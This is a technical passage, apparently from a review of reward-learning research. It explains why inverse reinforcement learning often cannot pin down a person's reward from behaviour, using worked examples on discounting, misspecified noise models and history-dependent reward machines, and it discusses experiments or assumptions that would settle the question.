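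An observer who only wants to predict the next visit in the same hallway doesn't need to know the cause. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes reduced-form economics, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences or assuming people are rational. This approach can predict the effects of a policy if similar policies have varied enough in the past. Denmark's high tax on new cars had varied little, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated people's preferences and simulated what would happen if the tax fell. Such a prediction could be wrong if the model represented a habit as a preference.

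### Changing one's mind about the future

Some mistakes are systematic enough for an observer to model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who don't discount the future at a constant rate. In many experiments, hyperbolic discounting fits human behaviour better than a constant rate does. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value.

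In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than staying at home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

People can respond to this inconsistency in different ways. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership.

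Resolute people can seem to have a history-dependent reward when they don't. Suppose a resolute person can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for 1.5. At the start, these are worth 1 and 0.75, so the person takes the 1. If the same choice comes three steps later, the two rewards are worth 0.25 and 0.3 as judged from the start, so the person waits. As with deadlines, comparing histories of equal length avoids this mistake. Naive and sophisticated people don't cause it, because with a Markov reward their preferences in a given state are always the same.

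Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy people, whether naive or sophisticated, determines their reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, as long as every episode must end. This leaves one number free for each state, as with ordinary discounting. But the modified shaping can change which actions are best for a person who wants to overcome their impatience.

Suppose a naive person gets a reward of 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and nothing for the benefits. Buying is still worth 1 more than staying at home, and exercising is still worth 1 less than going home, so this person makes the same choices with the same probabilities as the original person. But a consistent planner with γ = 0.9 would exercise under the original reward and go home under the new one. Even an observer who knew exactly how the person discounted the future couldn't tell whether the person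 was failing to do something worthwhile or just liked having a membership.

The same problem arises outside gyms. In almost any environment that satisfies the theorem's conditions, every reward has an alternative that fits the behaviour equally well but gives a consistent planner different optimal policies. The exception is when the person discounts the first step by exactly γ.

### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

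In practice, an observer's model of someone's mistakes will be at least slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the two standard noise models tolerate only a wrong temperature. If the observer just wants an optimal policy, the noise model that Topper and colleagues use also works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no errors. None of these models tolerates a wrong discount or a wrong account of how the world works.

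This suggests that an observer can safely ignore some habits. If the person gets a reward of 0.5 for each delivery and also has a mild habit of alternating, the best choice is still the most common one. An observer who ignored the habit would overestimate the reward but still find the optimal policy. But if the person dislikes deliveries and makes them out of a strong habit, the worst choice is the most common one, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the person likes deliveries.

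Skalse and Abate conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar worst-case result, but in its experiments, across several biases and environments, the reward error consistently fell as the model came closer to the person's real behaviour. Improving the model therefore seems worthwhile, although a good fit to the behaviour can't establish that the improvement was in the planner, where it belongs, rather than in the reward.

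### Limiting the size of mistakes instead

The observer can also avoid assuming what kind of mistakes people make. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the observer to set a limit on how much each demonstrator loses by acting suboptimally. The method then keeps every reward under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit.

The paper uses Markov rewards, so applying it to the hallway requires an observer who knows how the memory works. Suppose the person starts empty-handed and the reward is 1 for one kind of visit and 0 for the others. The person's discounted average reward per step is about 0.19 below an optimal plan's if the reward is for deliveries or for picking up a first cup. It is 0.73 below if the reward is for fetching extra cups, and 0.79 below if it is for visiting the office empty-handed. A maximum shortfall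 of 0.2 would therefore rule out all but the rewards for deliveries and first cups among these four.

However, the limit can't rule out indifference, which fits any behaviour, or a weak enough version of any other goal, including a slight dislike of deliveries. The paper acknowledges that uninformative rewards always remain and adds criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and shrinks it if the new demonstrator often does things that the others never did and has a low enough limit. The paper also proves that the observer can come close to the set of rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour and the limits are accurate. But the observer can't get the limits from behaviour alone. Saying that a demonstrator loses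 at most 0.2 is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although less specific than a full model of the demonstrator's habits.

### When people judge a whole episode

Asking people to compare episodes avoids having to model how they plan, but people can also misjudge the episodes. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) studied this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When the researchers later asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

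A sum of momentary pains can't explain this choice, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 more seconds of it, and so should be worse however later pain is discounted. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people judge a painful episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasts.

One interpretation is that the volunteers' reward was Markov but their judgement was biased. On this view, they cared about how much each moment hurt, but chose more pain because their memories left out its duration. They would change their minds if they could remember every second accurately.

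Alternatively, they might really have valued the shape of the whole episode. An experience that ends gently may be better to have had, even if it contains more pain. The reward would then depend on history. If there are finitely many levels of pain, a reward machine could represent it by storing the worst level so far and giving the reward at the end.

The four-trajectory test can't separate these interpretations. Suppose a patient scores each treatment by the average of its worst and last levels of pain, where lower is better. Each treatment begins with pain at 8 or 2, leaves the patient in the same condition either way, and continues with pain at 6 or 2.

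| Beginning | Score if the pain is then 6 | Score if the pain is then 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain of 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Pain of 2 | 6 | 2 |

If the reward were Markov, the two diagonals would have the same total, but here they add up to 9 and 11. The test correctly detects that the patient's judgements depend on history, but it would give the same result whether the patient valued gentle endings or had forgotten how long the pain lasted.

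The experiment was small, and ten of the volunteers chose the shorter trial, so it doesn't show that everyone judges pain in this way. But it is good evidence that a comparison made afterwards can differ from the sum of the pain felt at each moment. A doctor who trusted such comparisons might prolong a painful procedure to give it a milder ending, while one who thought the patient's memory was in error would finish as soon as possible. Choosing between these approaches requires deciding whether the patient is a better judge during the procedure or after it.

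## What further evidence or assumptions would settle the matter?

Watching one person in one unchanging hallway leaves several questions open. Changing the discount, deliberately causing a spill and making an assumption about simplicity each rule out different rewards or memories, but none of them settles every question alone.

### Changing the discount

An action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows, and choices reveal only the combination. An observer can separate the two if the discount changes while the reward stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove that, as long as actions have varied enough effects, choices under two different discounts determine, up to a constant, a reward that depends on state and action.

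In the hallway, the delivery reward and the pickup reward lead to the same behaviour at a discount of 0.9. At 0.5 they don't.

| Discount | Reward | Fetches coffee when empty-handed | Goes to the office when carrying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Delivery or pickup | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.5 | Delivery | 56.9% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | Pickup | 65.3% | 59.1% |

An impatient person has less reason to fetch coffee if the reward comes only on delivery, and more reason if it comes straight away. At the usual error rates, about 260 choices by an empty-handed person at the lower discount would be enough to distinguish the two rewards.

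An observer with no candidates in mind can calculate the answer directly, if they know how the memory works. Let x be the reward for a coffee visit when carrying minus the reward for one when empty-handed. It is 0 for the delivery reward and −1 for the pickup reward. Both visits leave the person carrying, so what follows is worth the same after either, and the soft Bellman equations give

V(carrying) − V(empty) = x + L,

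where L is the log of the chance of fetching coffee when empty-handed divided by the chance when carrying. The observer can measure L. The log-odds of fetching coffee when empty-handed equal a fixed difference in reward plus γ(x + L). Subtracting the log-odds at one discount from those at the other removes the fixed difference. For the person with the delivery reward, this leaves

0.459 − 0.277 = 0.9(x + 0.510) − 0.5(x + 0.554),

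so x = 0. For the person with the pickup reward, it leaves

0.459 − 0.634 = 0.9(x + 0.510) − 0.5(x + 0.467),

so x = −1. The other rewards then follow, up to a constant.

Solving for x means dividing by the difference between the discounts, so the discounts shouldn't be too close. If they were 0.9 and 0.89, underestimating the 61.3% by 0.4 of a percentage point would lead us to mistake the delivery reward for the pickup reward. With 0.9 and 0.5, moving x as far would take an error of about 17 points.

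A second discount also helps with memory states that the observer has split unnecessarily. The person who wanted a second cup almost as much as to deliver the first was indistinguishable from the original person at a discount of 0.9. At 0.5, they would take a single cup to the office 56% of the time instead of 67%.

An observer can't set someone's discount, but a chance that the task will end has the same effect as lowering it, if the person knows about that chance and plans for it. If the building closes for good after each visit with probability 4/9, the next step counts for 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 as much as this one. The observer could instead find a second, less patient person, but would then have to assume that both people have the same reward.

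### Checking whether two demonstrators are enough

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check as stated. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each demonstrator's behaviour gives a formula for the reward that contains that demonstrator's unknown value function. The two demonstrators share a reward, so their formulas must agree for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown values.

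The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The matrix can't have full rank, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. It contains only the dynamics and the discounts, so an observer can check its rank before recording any behaviour.

If the memory's transitions are known, the same test works in the product process. The patrol robot has 48 possible pairs of cell and memory state and four actions, so the test would involve 192 equations in 96 unknowns and require a rank of 95.

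When only the discount differs, the test is simpler. The observer subtracts every other action's transition probabilities from the first action's, stacks the results and checks that the stacked matrix has rank n − 1. The hallway passes because its two visits lead to different memory states.

The condition held in all 100 random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, each with 18 states and five actions. It can fail in more realistic environments, for example when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the demonstrator does. A bonus for sunny days then raises the value of every action equally, so no number of demonstrators can reveal it.

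A memory that only counts steps is like the weather in this respect. The person who preferred the office for 50 trips might also get an extra reward of 1 on each of those trips wherever they went, and no observer could tell from their choices. The extra reward wouldn't matter for predicting those choices, as long as the person couldn't control the count.

### Why a new environment may not help

Cao and colleagues' theorem also covers two environments with the same discount, but it assumes that the reward for each state and action stays the same when the dynamics change. A reward machine gives its reward for the event that actually occurs, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that an observer could separate delivery from pickup by rearranging the building.

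If the corridors became so confusing that the person ended up at the wrong place one time in five, then under either reward they would set out for coffee 57% of the time when empty-handed and for the office 58% of the time when carrying. The two rewards differ only by a potential on "carrying", and its contributions cancel whatever the probability of each event, as they did when the walls of the patrol grid moved. New dynamics therefore can't separate the two rewards unless they change the discount or let the task end. The contributions would no longer cancel if the person received the 0.9 for setting out towards the coffee machine, whether or not they got there.

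New environments are more useful for questions about the memory itself. They can trigger events missing from the original record and show whether the memory is part of the world, as unlocking the office door did.

### Finding the missing experiment

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* gives a way to find out which event to trigger. It considers two fully specified models of an environment with hidden memory, and a fixed policy that collected the data. If both models give the same probability to every history the policy can produce, no amount of data from that policy will change the odds between them.

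One example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner's records can't show whether lateness persists into the next period, because the planner never uses the route in that period. Sending a single shipment along the route straight after a late delivery would test this.

In the paper's maze, where an agent can wait or run, the first observation is "left" or "right", with equal probability. One model stores this observation and the other doesn't. Whenever the agent waits after that, both models produce "left" or "right" at random. If the agent runs, the model that stored the first observation produces it again, while the other still produces a random one.

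An agent that always waits never changes the odds between the models, even though it visits both the "left" and the "right" memory states. A single run would either rule out the first model or double the odds in its favour.

If the agent may only wait, the paper's search through combinations of memory states proves that the data can't separate the models. If the agent may also run, the search finds the experiment that would separate them, which is to run after seeing "left". The search gave the same answer as a brute-force check of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models tested.

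Planning one step at a time is a poor substitute for this search. In all four of the paper's test environments, no first action provides any information, so a one-step planner has to choose it arbitrarily. In one environment, a gambling machine pays out fully only after the agent pulls two different arms in the right order. Neither pull is informative by itself, and one-step planning never found the combination, although a search over whole sequences did.

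Random exploration worked about as well as designed experiments in these four small environments, because the informative sequences were short. In a corridor where the agent had to take eight particular actions, five designed trials raised the odds in favour of the true model by a factor of about 1,000, while five random trials typically raised them by about 15%.

The paper is about models of environments, but its method also applies to rewards if we change who acts. The observer sets the situation, for example by spilling the coffee or leaving the person alone, and the demonstrator's choice is the output. Each candidate is a reward machine together with the choice probabilities it implies. Watching without intervening corresponds to always waiting in the maze.

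Suppose a spill resets the person's memory to "empty" under one candidate but leaves it at "carrying" under the other. The search starts with both candidates at "empty". A coffee visit moves both to "carrying", and a spill then moves only the first back to "empty". The first candidate then predicts that the person will go to the office 39% of the time, and the second predicts 63%. The missing experiment is therefore to spill the coffee just after the person fetches it and watch what they do next. This lets the observer produce the 31 or so spills they need instead of waiting for rare accidents.

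As with unlocking the door, the person has to notice the spill and not come to expect more spills. Otherwise, the observer would have to recalculate both candidates' choice probabilities.

The search is also useful when it finds nothing. The delivery and pickup rewards imply the same choices in both memory states, so the search would prove that no spill or free cup can separate the two rewards, and the observer would know to change the discount instead.

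The method needs two candidates to compare. The active method of Shehab and colleagues starts from many possible machines, but its queries are only about histories, and it doesn't change the environment.

### Assuming a limited or minimal memory

When experiments are impossible, the observer must rely on assumptions. The most basic is a limit on the number of memory states, without which some reward can explain almost any behaviour. Shehab and colleagues guarantee the right answer, up to policy-equivalence, for any limit at least as large as the true number. A generous limit is therefore safe, but it makes the problem larger. Raising it from four to eight for the patrol increases the sufficient history length from 256 steps to 1,024 and the number of possible transition tables from 4.3 billion to about 8 × 10²⁸.

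If the limit on the machine's size is too low, the solver may fail, which alerts the observer. But if the record ends before the extra memory affects any choice, a machine that is too small will fit the record perfectly.

Shehab and colleagues also choose the smallest machine that fits, which assumes that the demonstrator remembers only what its recorded choices require. This assumption removes unnecessary splits, such as the one between one cup and two, but also distinctions that matter to the demonstrator and don't show in its behaviour. In the block-stacking task with a forbidden arrangement, it merged success and failure.

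Choosing the smallest machine does not always leave a single candidate. There are four ways to complete the hallway's transition table for a spill, and each gives a machine with two memory states, so size is no reason to prefer the sensible one.

### Assuming a simple reward

Even when the memory is known, the observer still has to choose among rewards that differ by shaping. The observer could prefer the reward with the fewest non-zero entries. Alternatively, the observer could arrange each reward's entries in a grid, with a row for each visit and a column for each memory state, and prefer a grid of low rank. In a grid of rank 1, every column is a multiple of a single pattern. The three hallway rewards from earlier compare as follows.

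| Reward | Non-zero entries | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid on delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Paid on pickup | 2 | 1 |
| v set to zero | 4 | 2 |

Low rank rules out the third reward, which describes someone who ignores the future, but it can't distinguish delivery from pickup. Counting non-zero entries selects delivery, which would be a mistake if the person enjoyed picking up a first cup and slightly disliked going back with a full one. The observer would then predict that at a discount of 0.5 the person would fetch coffee 56.9% of the time, when the true figure is 65.3%.

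Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study both kinds of simplicity for rewards that change with time instead of with a memory of events. Their sparse rewards change as seldom as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each stretch for as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new one. They prove that this minimises the number of changes.

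A reward that changes with time suits the person who switched preferences after 50 trips, because it needs only one switch to describe them, while a reward machine needed 51 memory states. It suits the coffee deliverer badly, because their preference depends on what they last did, not on the time. If the observer averaged the choices made at each step over many mornings, the result after the first few steps would look like a constant reward with almost no preference for either place.

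The algorithm can also date a change too early. Where the behaviour allows a range of dates, working backwards gives the earliest one.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's low-rank assumption is that the reward at each time is a weighted sum of a few patterns, which the observer doesn't know in advance. A mouse's reward might combine one pattern for water and one for home, with weights that change as the mouse drinks. Minimising the rank exactly is hard in general, so they solve an easier approximation. Even an exact solution wouldn't identify the patterns, because two mixtures of "water" and "home" can produce the same rewards as the original two patterns. The solution might also combine two separate desires into one if their strengths always rose and fell together.

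Assuming that the reward is a combination of known patterns is a stronger assumption and can settle more. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes by itself. Observing the firm under two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the behaviour determined all three weights exactly. That result would not be guaranteed if the observer left out something the firm cared about.

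### Acting without a unique answer

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to choose between compatible rewards, because they all lead to the same behaviour. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this. Suppose an observer has watched demonstrators in two environments and wants to act in a third. Any reward that fits the first two will give optimal behaviour in the third if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further.

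They tried this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The wind changes by itself, so no number of demonstrators can determine the reward. But after four demonstrators, each with a different pattern of wind, a fifth would not have narrowed the possible rewards any further. An agent trained on one of the remaining rewards then behaved optimally under a pattern of wind that none of the four had faced.

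*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping all the compatible rewards when they conflict. The observer finds the largest loss each possible decision could have under any compatible reward, then makes the decision for which that loss is smallest. The size of that loss measures how inadequate the data are for the purpose. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary compatible reward and treat it as true, without estimating the loss if it is wrong.

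The same data can be adequate for one purpose and poor for another. Suppose the observer knows how the hallway memory works and that every reward is between 0 and 1. A robot that alternates between the coffee machine and the office is optimal under every compatible reward, so the worst-case loss is zero. But if the observer wants to know how much better "coffee, office" is than "coffee, coffee", the difference could be anything from 0.09 to 0.9, depending on which compatible reward is the true one. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.495, which could be wrong by 0.405.

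Uncertainty about the memory can also affect what a robot should do. In one example, the robot has just spilled its coffee, and the observer doesn't know whether the person would still value a visit to the office. If the visit is worthless without coffee, going straight there loses 0.47 compared with the best plan. If the visit still earns 1, going back for coffee first loses 0.53. The robust policy is to go back for coffee 47% of the time, which limits the expected loss to 0.25 in either case.

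This is a strange way to behave if the observer is nearly sure that nobody wants an empty cup. The worst-case rule uses no probabilities, so an absurd possibility counts as much as a sensible one. An observer who gave the absurd possibility a 1% chance would always send the robot back for coffee, at an expected loss of about 0.005. That figure depends on the 1%, which can't be inferred from the record. If the observer has no basis for choosing a probability and a loss of 0.25 is too high, they can run the spill experiment.
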